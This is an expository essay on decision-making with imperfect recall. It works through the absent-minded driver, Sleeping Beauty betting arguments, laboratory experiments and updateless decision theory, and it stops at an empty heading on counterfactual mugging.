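When the agent has only one information set, the shared-policy check with halving accepts exactly the policies that are best in advance. The agent that always chooses B fails the check, because it compares 6 with the 10 it would get from choosing A both times.

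With more information sets, neither statement holds in reverse. Tewolde and colleagues show this with the example whose payoff is 5lrx + r(1 − x). The agent can take L, R or C at one information set, and X or Y at another. It gets 5 for taking L, then R, then X. It gets 1 for taking R, then Y, and 0 for any other sequence. L and R belong to the same information set, so the agent can take one after the other only if it randomises.

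| Policy | Expected payoff | Best in advance | Passes shared-policy check with halving | Passes single-action check with thirding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L or R with equal probability, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Always C, and X at the other set | 0 | no | no | yes |

An agent that always takes C can't gain by changing one action. If it takes L once, it will take C next, and if it takes R once, it will take X next. Both sequences are worth 0. The agent would gain 5/4 by tossing a fair coin between L and R at every decision point in the set, so its policy fails the shared-policy check. It would miss this gain if it considered only policies that don't randomize, because always taking L and always taking R are also worth 0.

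An agent that always takes R in the first information set and Y in the second gets 1. It cannot do better by changing its behaviour in only one set. To get 5/4 it would have to change both at once, and the shared-policy check does not test such changes. Tewolde and colleagues compare such an agent to a team in which a different member controls each information set. Every member may be doing the best thing given what the others do, while the team as a whole does badly.

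If the agent never passes through the same information set twice, changing one action has the same effect as changing the policy for the whole set, and the two belief rules agree. The two checks then accept the same policies.

### The first-order conditions

To find the highest point of a smooth curve, one usually looks for places where the slope is zero. This can miss a maximum at the edge of the permitted range. An agent can't choose A with a probability above 1, for example, even if its payoff is still rising there. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions extend the method to problems with limits of this kind. (Kuhn is the same Harold Kuhn who distinguished perfect from imperfect recall.)

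For a policy, the conditions require that at every information set, all the actions the agent sometimes takes have the same slope and no other action has a greater one. By the slope identity, each slope is the number of visits to the set times the action's value now. So at a set the agent reaches, the conditions mean that it takes only actions with the highest value now, which is the single-action check. At a set it never reaches, all the slopes are zero, so the conditions hold automatically.

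Tewolde and colleagues conclude that a policy passes the single-action check with thirding if and only if it meets the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for maximising the ex ante payoff.

The theorem explains why the best policy passes the local check and why others can too. The highest peak always meets the first-order conditions, but so do lower peaks, some valleys and some flat places. In the two-act example, q = 1 is the highest peak, q = 0 is a lower peak at the edge of the range, and q = 3/8 is the bottom of the valley between them. The original driver's payoff, 4p − 3p², has one peak and no valley, so his local check can lead him only to the best policy. His example therefore makes the check look more reliable than it is in general.

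Always taking C passes the local check even though a small departure from it can do better. If the agent takes L and R with probability ε/2 each, it gains 5ε²/4, which is positive for every ε above zero. The gain has no first-order part because the agent must depart from C twice to gain anything. In a variant that Tewolde and colleagues also consider, chance makes the last choice, picking X or Y with equal probability. Taking R once is then worth 1/2, so always taking C no longer passes. The only policy that passes mixes L and R.

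A driver looking for the seventeenth exit can get stuck with a policy of always exiting, even though he never reaches it that way. Continuing once would only take him to the second exit, which is also worth nothing, so the policy passes the single-action check. He would have to continue sixteen times before exiting to gain anything, and the check considers only one change at a time.

### Forgetting without absent-mindedness

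An agent can get stuck in a poor policy even if it never visits the same information set twice. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper, the agent chooses left or right, forgets which it chose, and then chooses left or right again. The best policy is to go right both times, but going left both times also passes the local check.

The man who hides a key in one of two drawers can be in this position. Suppose the right-hand drawer has a lock, so hiding and finding the key there is worth 10 to him, while hiding and finding it in the left-hand drawer is worth 6. He gets nothing if he opens the wrong drawer first. If he habitually uses the left drawer, he has no reason to hide the key on the right, because he will later look on the left, and no reason to look on the right, because he will have hidden it on the left.

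The payoffs are the same as in the two-act example, but hiding and looking are now separate information sets. The shared-policy check let the earlier agent replace both Bs at once, but it lets this man change only how he hides the key or only how he looks for it, so it doesn't help him. He could also choose the right-hand drawer with probability 3/8 both times, which passes and is again worth 3.75. This is no longer his worst policy, since always hiding the key in one drawer and looking in the other is worth nothing.

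If he remembered where he put the key, he could reason backwards. Wherever he hides it, he will look there, so he should hide it on the right. Piccione and Rubinstein note that under perfect recall, an agent that cannot improve its policy at any single information set has the best policy. The agent must also check the sets it doesn't expect to reach. Even with a good memory, he might plan to hide the key on the left, and to look on the left even if he has hidden it on the right. His actual choices under this plan would pass the check, but his plan for a key on the right would fail it.

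The rule of Battigalli (1997) would reject that plan, because it lets an agent change its present action together with its behaviour at sets the plan would never have reached. The man could switch to hiding the key on the right and looking there. As Piccione and Rubinstein summarise the results in their rejoinder, every best policy passes Battigalli's rule, and every policy that passes his rule passes the single-action check. But some policies that pass his rule are not the best. The forgetful man reaches the same set when he looks for his key, wherever he has hidden it, so he has no unreached sets to revise and the rule does not reject his plan to use the left drawer.

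Forward revision can leave an agent stuck too. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example with this structure. A traveller will come to two inns, one red and one blue, in either order with equal probability. He can see each inn's colour when he reaches it but can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Stopping at the first inn is worth 3, stopping at the second is worth nothing, and passing both is worth 2. He should plan to stop whichever colour he sees, which guarantees him 3.

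But if he has been planning to pass both inns, then when he reaches the red inn he thinks it is equally likely to be his first or his second. Stopping there is worth 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5. Passing it and stopping at the blue inn, if that is still ahead, is worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 2 = 1. Passing both is worth 2, so he keeps to his plan. If he had planned to stop at whichever inn he reached, he would know that this was his first. He can't learn this by revising his plan now, because forward revision doesn't change what he has already done.

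### Choosing among the policies that pass

One response is to make the check stricter. Lambert and colleagues define a hierarchy of four versions of equilibrium, from loosest to strictest, based on single-action deviations in games with any number of players. Every finite game has at least one equilibrium of each kind. The strictest is a perfect equilibrium, which in ordinary game theory means roughly that the players' choices remain sensible if everyone occasionally makes a mistake.

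Allowing for mistakes would eliminate the policy of always taking C. If the agent sometimes took R by accident, taking L now would have some chance of leading to the payoff of 5, while C would still be worth nothing. But rare mistakes would not eliminate the policy of always choosing B, even though it is a poor one. If the agent chose A by accident one time in a hundred, choosing A now would be worth only 0.10, compared with 5.94 for B.

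The agent could also start with some policy and improve it in small steps. Tewolde and colleagues point out that methods which follow the slope of the ex ante payoff can find policies that pass the single-action check. The policy they find depends on the starting point. In the two-act example, an agent that starts with q above 3/8 moves towards always choosing A, and one that starts below 3/8 moves towards always choosing B.

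A fair coin is a good starting point in that example, but not in every problem. Suppose an agent acts three times and gets 10 if it always chooses A, 6 if it chooses B at least twice, and nothing if it chooses B exactly once. If it tosses a fair coin at its other two decision points, choosing A now gives an expected payoff of 4 and choosing B now gives 4.5. It therefore moves towards B and ends up with 6. It needed to start with a probability of A above 6/11 to get 10. Trying several starting points and comparing the results would help, but that requires the ex ante payoff, which the local check was supposed to make unnecessary.

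People who want to coordinate face a similar problem. In *Initiating Coordination*, Weirich (2007) argues that players may fail to coordinate even if they know the payoffs and know that each of them maximises utility among his strategies. He argues that they will reach the equilibrium that is best for them all if they maximise utility first among their intentions and then among their acts.

For the man with the key, this would mean forming an intention to use the right-hand drawer and then acting on it. But he forgets where he put the key, so he can't remember this intention either, since it would tell him. He would have to work it out again, reasoning that the right-hand drawer is better and that he must therefore have chosen it. Given the payoffs, he should look there if he thinks the probability that he used it is above 3/8. He will be confident enough if he trusts his earlier reasoning,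 but not if he has years of evidence that he always uses the left drawer.

Aumann and colleagues would have the agent choose at the planning stage, when it can compare whole policies and pick the best. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, they add that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal when the driver acts. The check on the road confirms the plan, so it doesn't have to choose among the policies that pass. An agent that always chooses B would pass the check too, but on their view this is not a defect, because an agent that had planned properly would be choosing A.

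In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass also have players commit to strategies before the game starts, but those strategies must remain optimal even at points the players don't expect to reach. The players therefore compare whole policies while also attending to unreached points, as the man with the good memory needed to do.

The planning stage solves the selection problem for an agent that has one and uses it well, but it helps less when an agent inherits a bad policy from a careless designer. Such an agent can calculate that always choosing A would be worth 10, but if it controls only its present act and expects its other act to be B, it still does better to choose B. Piccione and Rubinstein's disagreement with Aumann and colleagues over what an agent controls therefore matters more in the two-act example. The original driver could reach his best policy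 by checking single actions, so he lost nothing by controlling only his present act, while the agent that always chooses B gets 4 less than it would by always choosing A.

Even planning a whole policy in advance may not settle which one to choose when there is an opponent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a footballer who chooses a side for her penalty kick before the whistle and chooses again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She can succeed only if her choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she and the goalkeeper both choose sides at random every time, neither side is better for her at either decision, so her policy passes the single-action check. Settling on one side in advance would raise her expected payoff against this goalkeeper from 0 to 1. But a goalkeeper who knew her plan would dive to that side, and she would then want a different plan.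 No pair of policies that randomise afresh at each decision is stable when the players can change their whole policies. If she could remember the result of a single coin toss, she could use it for both choices, so that they always matched and the goalkeeper still had to guess.

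## Checking whether the agent would keep its policy

A driver who has decided in the bar to continue with probability 2/3 may still drop that policy if he can reconsider it. He might reconsider on the road, when he can change only the rest of the trip, or in the bar, when he can still choose how he will reason on the road. A bookmaker might also sell him several bets that each look good when he buys them but together lose money however the trip ends. A policy can pass one of these tests and fail another, so calling it stable means little without saying what the agent is free to change.

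### An offer on the road

In their rejoinder, Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that the driver has a computer program that works out the rational policy for any road like his. He runs it at each intersection, and it gives him a probability of continuing. He can then type Y or N. If he types Y, the program acts on that probability. If he types N, it erases itself and leaves a simpler program that continues with some other probability, q, at this intersection and any later one.

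It seems that a rational driver should type Y whatever q is, because the program has already found the rational policy. But suppose its result is 2/3 and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection. With thirding beliefs, he gives the first intersection a probability of 3/5. Typing Y is then worth 1.6 to him, and typing N is worth

1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

N is better for every q between 0 and 2/3. It is best at q = 1/3, where he expects 1.8.

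He prefers to switch to N because, given his beliefs, the gain if he is at the second intersection outweighs the loss if he is at the first. But he sees the question at the second intersection only if he typed Y at the first, where N looked just as attractive. If he types N whenever he can, he will type it at the first intersection on every trip, and his average payoff will fall from 4/3 to 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein find that the driver would keep only one policy whatever q is, continuing with probability 4/9. (The rejoinder prints 5/9 as the probability of continuing, but their original paper and the calculation both give it as the probability of exiting.) If his program gives 4/9, he expects about 1.64 from typing Y and less from switching to any other q. They add that it is easy to find a test that this policy fails. One is to show him the same screen in the bar with q = 2/3, where typing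 N raises his average payoff from about 1.19 to 1.33.

An agent that never tosses a coin can face the same temptation. In another example from Piccione and Rubinstein, the agent can go left or right at each of three points, and it can't tell the first two apart. It gets 1 for going left three times, 3 for going left and then right twice, and nothing otherwise. Its best policy is always to go left. But when it reaches either of the first two points, it thinks it is equally likely to be at each, so switching to right for the rest of the way seems to be worth 1.5, even though it gets nothing if it switches at the first point.

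### Putting the offer into the tree

One reply is that a driver who can rewrite his program faces a different decision problem from one who can't, so the offer belongs in his decision tree. Piccione and Rubinstein come close to this in their original paper, where they say that a complete model should indicate whether the agent can choose when to decide, and how far it can use what it knows now to influence a later choice.

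Suppose the driver knows in the bar that the screen will offer him q = 1/3, and let n be the probability that he types N when he sees the question. If he types N at the first intersection, the trip is worth 1. If he types Y, he reaches the second intersection with probability 2/3, where typing N is worth 3 and typing Y is worth 2. His expected payoff is therefore

n + (1 − n) × 2/3 × (2 + n) = 4/3 + n/3 − 2n²/3.

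If he has to give the same answer every time, he should type Y, which is worth 4/3. If he can randomize, he should type N one time in four, which is worth 1.375. This 1.375 is more than any policy could give him on the original road, because the computer can now store something between one intersection and the next.

This plan also passes the single-action check. With n = 1/4, the driver sees the question 1.5 times per trip on average and assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first intersection. Both keys are then worth 5/3, so he has no reason to change his plan. Once the offer is in the tree, the driver's plan at the bar no longer conflicts with his choice on the road, and the intuition that a rational driver must always type Y also disappears.

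The reply is less helpful if the driver didn't foresee the offer. Because he forgets earlier intersections, the same offer could surprise him twice on one trip. He then has to judge whether he would have received it at the other intersection too. He is right to accept a rare offer, like the one from the autopilot, but not one that comes at every intersection.

### When a new plan carries a message

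A forgetful agent can also keep information it would otherwise lose by revising its plan midway. Piccione and Rubinstein show this in their Example 2, which is structured much like Battigalli's game of chance, where the agent forgets which way chance moved.

For example, a trader reads a long report in the morning that shows whether a firm is sound or failing, which are equally likely beforehand. She can close her position for a payoff of 2 or keep it open until the evening, when she will have forgotten the report and must buy or sell. Buying is worth 4 if the firm is sound, selling is worth 3 if it is failing, and the wrong choice is worth nothing.

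Her best plan is to close the position if the firm is failing, keep it open if the firm is sound, and buy in the evening. This plan is worth (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. But when she reads that the firm is failing, she would rather keep the position open and sell, which is worth 3 instead of 2.

This does not depend on uncertainty about where she is, since in the morning she knows exactly what the report says. Like Battigalli's agent, she gains from her new plan only if she can pass it on. An order to sell would preserve the part of the report she needs.

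If she can leave orders, she should plan from the start to keep the position open every day and leave an order that depends on the report, which gives an average of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that an agent that can postpone its decisions until it has seen the chance event can later choose better than one that decides everything in advance. Her wish to revise her plan shows that a message would be valuable to her, but the plan may still have been a good one for a day when she can't send a message.

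The driver's rewritten program also carries a message, but a cruder one, because it records only that he has passed an intersection. The trader's order records something about the world as well.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove that forward revision and the advance calculation give the same policies if two conditions hold. First, the agent is not absent-minded. Second, if two courses of events initially separate at a chance move and later lead to points the agent can't tell apart, the agent has passed through the same information sets on the way to both points. The trader's case violates the second condition because the two reports put her in different information sets, and she later forgets which one she was in.

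The man who forgets where he hid his key meets both conditions, since his problem involves no chance. With forward revision, he can change both where he hides the key and where he looks for it, so he switches from the left-hand drawer, worth 6, to the right-hand one, worth 10. The wider revision helps him here if he still has his new habit when he looks for the key.

### An offer in the bar

Suppose the driver can change how he reasons before he sets out. He knows which policy each way of reasoning would lead him to follow on the road, so he only has to compare the policies' average payoffs. If he combines forward revision with thirding, he will settle on 4/9, which has an average payoff of 32/27. He should give up as much as 4/27 of a unit of payoff, or about 0.15, to become a driver who settles on 2/3. A driver who already settles on 2/3 has nothing to gain from changing how he reasons.

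A driver whose policy is to continue with probability 4/9 would therefore keep it whatever he is offered on the road, but not when he gets this offer in the bar. If his policy is to continue with probability 2/3, he would keep it in the bar but not on the road. The offer in the bar seems the better guide. The driver who accepts it expects to gain 0.15 per trip and, on average, does. The driver who types N at each opportunity expects to gain 0.2 but loses 1/3. Someone who favours judging from the road may object that this measures the loss from the bar. But the driver collects the same payoffs over many trips no matter who adds them up.

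The single-action check correctly leads the driver to 2/3, but it can leave the agent that chooses between A and B with 6 instead of 10. Before starting, that agent should be willing to give up as much as 4 to use a procedure that compares whole policies. If resources are no constraint, an agent that expects many different problems should choose a procedure that finds the best policy for each one according to the agent's prior beliefs. Decision theorists call this an updateless procedure.

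The replacement also has to last. A driver prone to forward revision can resolve in the bar to use 2/3, but the resolution alone won't help him if he can still revise it at the first intersection. He has to change how he will reason there, or give up the power to act on his reasoning.

### Bets that lose together

Philosophers often test whether an agent's beliefs are consistent by checking whether a bookmaker could exploit them. Suppose an agent accepts several bets because each seems favourable at the time, but together they lose money whatever happens. The agent could have foreseen this loss by adding up the bets, so something in its reasoning must be inconsistent.

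Piccione and Rubinstein describe "a sort of money pump" against the halving rule. Their example has the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, with one waking after heads and two after tails. At every waking, a bookmaker offers Beauty the same bet, which pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. Because the offer never changes, he doesn't need to know anything she doesn't.

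Under halving, she gives heads a probability of 1/2 and expects to gain 1/2 × $1.10 − 1/2 × $1 = $0.05, so she accepts. But if the coin lands tails, she accepts twice and loses $2, so on average she loses $0.45 per experiment.

She still wins $1.10 if the coin lands heads, so this isn't yet a sure loss. The bookmaker can make the loss certain by offering her, before the experiment, another bet that costs her $1.50 on heads and pays her $1.60 on tails. She values this bet at $0.05. With both kinds of bet, she loses $0.40 whichever way the coin lands.

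The trap works because she combines halving with single-action reasoning. She counts only the bet in front of her, although after tails she will make it twice. If she assumed that she accepts at every waking, she would refuse, because she would expect to lose $0.45. A thirder who counts only the present bet also refuses, because she expects to lose $0.30.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs gave the opposite argument in the 2010 paper *Putting a Value on Beauty*, showing that a bookmaker can exploit a thirder who uses evidential decision theory. Such a thirder counts the second waking twice. Her belief already gives tails more weight because tails involves two wakings, and she also doubles the payoff after tails because accepting now is evidence that she accepts at both wakings.

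Suppose the bookmaker offers her a bet at each waking that costs $3 after heads and pays $1 after tails. Counting the $2 she would win over the two tails wakings, she expects 1/3 × (−$3) + 2/3 × $2 = $0.33 and accepts. But heads and tails are equally likely, so she loses $0.50 per experiment on average. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker can offer her another bet before the experiment that pays $2.75 after heads and costs $2.25 after tails. She expects to gain $0.25 from it and accepts, but the bets together lose her $0.25 whichever way the coin lands.

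Here are the values of both repeated bets under each way of reasoning:

| How Beauty values the offer | +$1.10 after heads, −$1 per waking after tails | −$3 after heads, +$1 per waking after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Average per experiment | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |
| Thirding, present bet only | −$0.30 | −$0.33 |
| Halving, present bet only | +$0.05 | −$1.00 |
| Thirding, bets at every waking | −$0.97 | +$0.33 |
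| Halving, bets at every waking | −$0.45 | −$0.50 |

Thirding while counting only the present bet always agrees with the advance calculation about whether to accept such a bet, and so does halving while counting the bets at every waking. Halving gives the average payoff per experiment, and thirding gives two-thirds of that, because there are an average of 1.5 wakings per experiment. A bookmaker can't build a sure loss from bets that all have a positive average payoff.

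The betting arguments therefore test a belief rule together with a view about what the agent's choice covers. They can't show that thirding or halving by itself is wrong. Conitzer's doubts about inferring beliefs from decisions also apply to arguments from sure losses, which he counts as a special case of such inference.

### Milano and Perea's driver

Some philosophers think a betting argument can settle how the driver should choose his route. Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, offer two models of his problem and use the second to defend an unusual answer, about 0.53.

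In their first model, the driver doesn't know whether he will overlook neither exit, only the first, only the second, or both. He drives past any exit he overlooks, even if he meant to leave there. When he plans to exit, he gets home if he overlooks only the first exit, reaches the motel if he overlooks both, and otherwise ends up in the disastrous area. When he plans to continue, he always reaches the motel.

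Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.3 to overlooking only the first exit and 0.1 to overlooking both. Planning to exit is then worth 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.3, compared with 1 for continuing. When he notices an exit, he learns that he hasn't overlooked both. The probability that he overlooks only the first rises to 1/3, so exiting is worth 4/3 and is still better than continuing. Milano and Perea show that his preference never reverses in this model, whatever probabilities he starts with.

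The model avoids the conflict by changing the story, as the paper acknowledges. The original driver notices every exit he reaches and forgets it afterwards, while the driver in this model may reach an exit without ever noticing it.

Their second model keeps the original story. The driver considers six possibilities, which pair each of his three possible destinations with each of two times. At the second time, he is either at the second exit or already on the road to the disastrous area. Within each trip, he gives the two times equal probability. When he sees an exit, he can rule out only the possibility that it is the second time and he has already left the highway. Conditioning on this gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + p), as under thirding.

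He then chooses the p with the highest expected payoff, letting his beliefs change with p. This gives √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53, the result of combining thirding with a shared-policy deviation. Milano and Perea note that Schwarz gets the same number from thirding and evidential decision theory, but they say their own reasoning doesn't depend on that theory.

They also show how to get back to 2/3 without conditioning. The driver can move all the probability of the excluded possibility to the most similar one left, in which he is at the first exit and about to take it. This gives him the halving beliefs. They reject this method because it exposes him to a Dutch strategy, a series of bets over time that he would accept and that is sure to lose him money.

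Their bets concern whether he ends up safe, at home or in the motel, or in the disastrous area. He can buy one ticket in the bar and another at every exit. If he ends up safe, he has passed both exits and holds two of the road tickets. If he ends up in the disastrous area, he holds one. Let p be the probability that he gives to ending up safe when he is in the bar, and q the probability that he gives to it at an exit. Milano and Perea prove that he can avoid every Dutch strategy of this form if and only if

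q/(1 − q) = 2p/(1 − p).

They conclude that only their answer of 0.53 protects him from such losses. But the theorem restricts only how his beliefs on the road relate to his beliefs in the bar, and thirding satisfies it for any probability of continuing strictly between 0 and 1. For example, a driver who continues with probability 2/3 has p = 2/3 and, with thirding, q = 4/5. Both sides of the equation are then 4, so he is as safe as a driver who uses 0.53. The answer 0.53 comes from a further requirement, that his policy should look best from the road when he takes his choice to cover both exits.

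The proof also assumes that he judges the road tickets one at a time. Milano and Perea explain that he has no immediate control over his betting at the other exit. Yet they criticise other writers for holding his choice of route at the other exit fixed, arguing that the same person would reason the same way at both. This argument applies just as well to his bets.

If he judges his bets as he judges his route, he can be led into a certain loss. Suppose he continues with probability 0.528. In the bar, he buys a ticket that costs $2.20 if he ends up safe and pays $2.80 if he doesn't, which gives him an expected gain of about $0.16. At each exit, a bookmaker offers him a ticket that pays $1 if he ends up safe and costs $3 if he doesn't. When he is at an exit, he gives a probability of about 0.69 to ending up safe. He would buy two of these tickets if he ends up safe and one if he doesn't, so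 he expects to gain 0.69 × $2 − 0.31 × $3, or about $0.45, and accepts the offer. Together, the bets lose him $0.20 whether or not he ends up safe.

The halving driver who continues with probability 2/3 is in the opposite position. If he judges road tickets singly, he accepts one that costs $1 if he ends up safe and pays $3 if he doesn't, because he expects to gain $0.33. A ticket in the bar that pays $1.80 if he ends up safe and costs $3.20 if he doesn't completes a sure loss of $0.20. But if he counts the tickets at both exits, he expects to lose $0.33 and refuses the road ticket. These are the results for bets of this form:

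| Probability of continuing | Belief rule | How he judges road tickets | Can he suffer a sure loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | thirding | singly | no |
| 2/3 | halving | together | no |
| 0.53 | thirding | singly | no |
| 0.53 | thirding | together | yes |
| 2/3 | halving | singly | yes |

Milano and Perea's driver can therefore avoid Dutch strategies, but only if he treats his bets as separate choices and his route as a single choice. Under either of the two pairings that others have called safe, he can judge his bets and his route in the same way, and he arrives at 2/3.

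Avoiding sure losses is also a weak requirement. With 0.53, the driver earns about 0.06 less per trip than with 2/3, even if no bookmaker ever approaches him. Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is best in advance and that he should choose it if he can't change his policy along the way. But they think he can't rationally commit to either number if he has the choice. He would regret committing to 2/3 when he reached an exit, and committing to 0.53 would be irrational in the bar. The regret seems a poor reason to refuse to commit to 2/3, because the driver can predict it and avoiding it lowers his average payoff.

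### Drivers in the laboratory

Experimenters have tried to find out whether people in the driver's position keep their policies. The main difficulty is making participants forget. Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics can't produce absent-mindedness or control for it. They instead tested Gilboa's version of the problem, which replaces the one forgetful driver with two people.

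*Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) describes an experiment by Huck and Müller in which two participants formed a team with identical payoffs and each decided at one exit. Neither knew which exit was theirs or whether the other had already decided. When participants were randomly matched with new partners each time, their choices strongly supported the equilibrium that matches the policy that is best when chosen in advance. When the same two people played together repeatedly, they learned to have one exit and the other continue, which a single absent-minded driver cannot plan to do.

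The random pairings show that people can arrive at the driver's best policy without planning it together. They are weaker evidence about whether a forgetful person would keep it. Deck and Sarangi point out that a participant who exits also risks a partner's money and may deprive the partner of a decision. People who dislike doing either would exit less often than they would alone.

Deck and Sarangi made people forget by overloading their attention. They recruited 54 students at the University of Arkansas, often in busy places such as the student union, and gave them handheld computers. In each of thirty rounds, the students had five seconds to choose whether to exit or stay on a highway shown on a map, and to match a letter for ten cents. Each map appeared twice, with the first choice applying to the first exit and the second choice to the second. A memory test followed, and then a planning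 stage in which a single choice applied to both exits.

The students did forget most of the maps. On the fourteen test questions that Deck and Sarangi analysed, the students averaged 7.53 correct answers, while guessing would give 7. They did much better than chance on maps where the best choice didn't depend on memory, so they had understood the task.

One map had the driver's payoffs with a dollar added to each, so the first exit paid $1, the second $5 and the end of the road $2. About 65% of the students took the first exit, 14% took the second and 22% drove to the end. They earned about $1.80 on average, less than the $2 they would have earned by never exiting. 54% of the students planned to stay on the highway but took the first exit when choosing on the road, and 24% ended up where they had planned.

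The comparison is flawed because the planning stage offered only "always exit" and "always stay". On the road, the students could vary their choices from one appearance of a map to the next, in effect randomizing. We should therefore expect some difference between the stages even from people who reasoned perfectly. But the best policy on this map takes the first exit only a third of the time, and the students took it about twice as often.

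They also exited too often on a map where the two ways of reasoning don't conflict. Its payoffs were $2, $5 and $4, so never exiting was the best choice both when planning and on the road. Yet 64% took the first exit. Deck and Sarangi found this perplexing. The result suggests that the driver's paradox isn't the only reason people leave the highway early.

A larger experiment in Jena in 2009 removed the flaw in the planning stage. Both when planning and on the road, the 144 participants could choose almost any probability of exiting by filling an imaginary urn with a hundred balls marked "exit" or "continue". The computer drew from the urn at each exit. Participants planned first and then saw each map twice more, mixed in with many others. In half of the sessions, the computer randomly decided which of the two later choices applied to which exit, so even a participant with a perfect memory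 could not know which exit they were at.

On all ten sets of payoffs that should produce the conflict, the average probability that participants gave to continuing was lower on the road than in their plans. It was 69% as high in the sessions that relied on forgetting and 85% as high in the sessions with random assignment. Because everyone planned first, tiredness after many rounds may explain part of the gap.

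The direction of the gap fits forward revision, which makes exiting more attractive on the road, but another result suggests a simpler cause. Some participants had to guess which exit they were at, and those who guessed the second were more likely to exit. This held even when the computer assigned the exits at random and the guess was no better than a coin toss. These participants seem to have acted partly on a hunch about where they were, when they should have weighed both possibilities. If so, some of them departed from their plans because they ignored their uncertainty, not because they reasoned about it as Piccione and Rubinstein describe.

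## Choosing as if in advance when no planning took place

The drivers discussed so far could all have made a plan in the bar, whether or not they kept to it. But a driver may not think about the route until he reaches an exit, and then he has no plan to follow.

Updateless decision theory tells him to follow the plan he would have made. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, credits the theory to Wei Dai, who first described it there in August 2009. As a procedure, it has four steps:

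1. List the available policies, each of which prescribes an action, or a probability for each action, for every observation the agent might make.
2. Score each policy by its expected payoff, using the agent's beliefs from before any of these observations.
3. Pick the policy with the highest score.
4. Find out what that policy prescribes for the present observation, and do it.

The present observation enters only at the last step. The agent uses it to look up an action and never to change the scores.

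### Running the procedure at an exit

The driver can observe only that he is at an exit, so each policy is a single probability p of continuing. The expected payoff is 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3, so he continues with that probability.

If he reaches the second exit, he will think about the matter for what seems like the first time and get the same answer.

When Dai applied the theory to the driver, he treated the result of the random device as part of the observation. Suppose the driver rolls a die at each exit. A policy then states, for each of the six numbers, whether to exit, which makes 64 policies. Their scores depend only on how many numbers mean "exit":

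| Numbers that mean "exit" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 1 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.58 | 0 |

Fifteen policies tie for the best score. The driver could exit on a 1 or 2, for example, or on a 5 or 6. He can safely use one of these at the first exit and another at the second, because he rolls the die again at each exit. In other problems, an agent may need to break the tie the same way both times, for example if it gets 10 for choosing A twice, 10 for choosing B twice and nothing for a mixture.

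The word "updateless" suggests an agent that ignores evidence, but a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. In the comments on his post about the driver, Dai discussed a driver who gets an unreliable clue. Suppose each exit has a sign reading "first" or "second", put up by a careless road crew. On 40% of trips both signs read "first", on 40% both read "second", and on the remaining 20% both are correct. At either exit, the sign is therefore right 60% of the time. If the driver continues with probability p when he reads "first" and r when he reads "second", his expected payoff is

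0.4(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4r − 3r²) + 0.2p(4 − 3r).

| Policy | p | r | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the sign completely | 1 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Ignore the sign | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Best policy | 8/9 | 4/9 | 1.42 |

A driver who considers every way of responding to the sign can always do at least as well with it as without it. The commenter who raised the case had concluded that the driver should ignore the sign if it is a weak enough clue. That would be right if the driver's only other option were to trust it completely.

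In Dai's first version of the theory, the agent kept its prior beliefs but scored only the actions available after its present observation, rather than whole policies. The LessWrong page illustrates the fault with an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and then chooses between $10 and $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other side of the coin, chooses differently. If it thinks the simulation will take $10 with probability above 2/3, it does better to take $10 as well, so it can end up taking $10 every time. The man who always hid his key in the left-hand drawer kept doing so for the same reason. In the revised version, UDT 1.1, the agent scores whole policies and takes $20 because "always take $20" scores highest.

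### Dai's argument and its critics

In a September 2009 post on the absent-minded driver, Dai agrees with Aumann and colleagues that the driver should continue with probability 2/3. But he considers their local check a detour, because it requires the driver to have beliefs about which exit he is at, and it can accept several policies or none. The driver could simply recompute the best plan at each exit instead.

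He offers some guesses about why they didn't propose this. It may have seemed too obvious to publish, or too alien for people to follow. They may have felt that the probability of being at the first exit should matter. They weren't thinking of an artificial agent that can adopt any decision theory it likes, and they were trying to resolve one inconsistency rather than looking for a common solution to many.

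The complaint is a little unfair to Aumann and colleagues, whose driver uses the check only to confirm a plan he has already made. It applies more strongly to a driver who has no plan.

One commenter doubted that recomputing the plan would work in more complicated problems, and imagined a driver who turns left or right depending on a restaurant's menu he reads on a billboard. Either way, he then comes to two exits, and all four exits look alike. The commenter suggested that perhaps the driver should plan only his first move from the start and use the local check after that, but did not work out the example. If the measure is expected payoff from the start, this mixed procedure cannot do better than the updateless policy, because whatever the driver does under it is itself a policy that he already scored when choosing the updateless one.

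Dai himself raised a harder difficulty in the comments, which is that the theory seems incomplete as an account of what the driver should believe, because it gives the right answer without using his probability of being at the first exit. The driver whose autopilot woke him at a randomly picked arrival had a good use for such a probability. It therefore goes too far to reply that no such probability exists because the driver is at both exits on some trips.

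Another commenter, following the economist Uzi Segal, showed how a driver could use location beliefs and still arrive at the advance calculation. Let V be the value of the trip to a driver at an exit, and let α = 1/(1 + p) be his thirding probability of being at the first. If he is at the first and continues, he will be at an exit again, in a situation that looks exactly like this one, so he values it at V again:

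V = αpV + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

Solving for V gives 4p − 3p², the score he would have calculated in the bar. But the calculation uses V as the value of the trip at the second exit. With p = 2/3, V is 4/3, while the trip is worth 2 there. The driver can work out the correct value, so he gets the right formula only by using a value he knows is wrong.

### Counterfactual mugging

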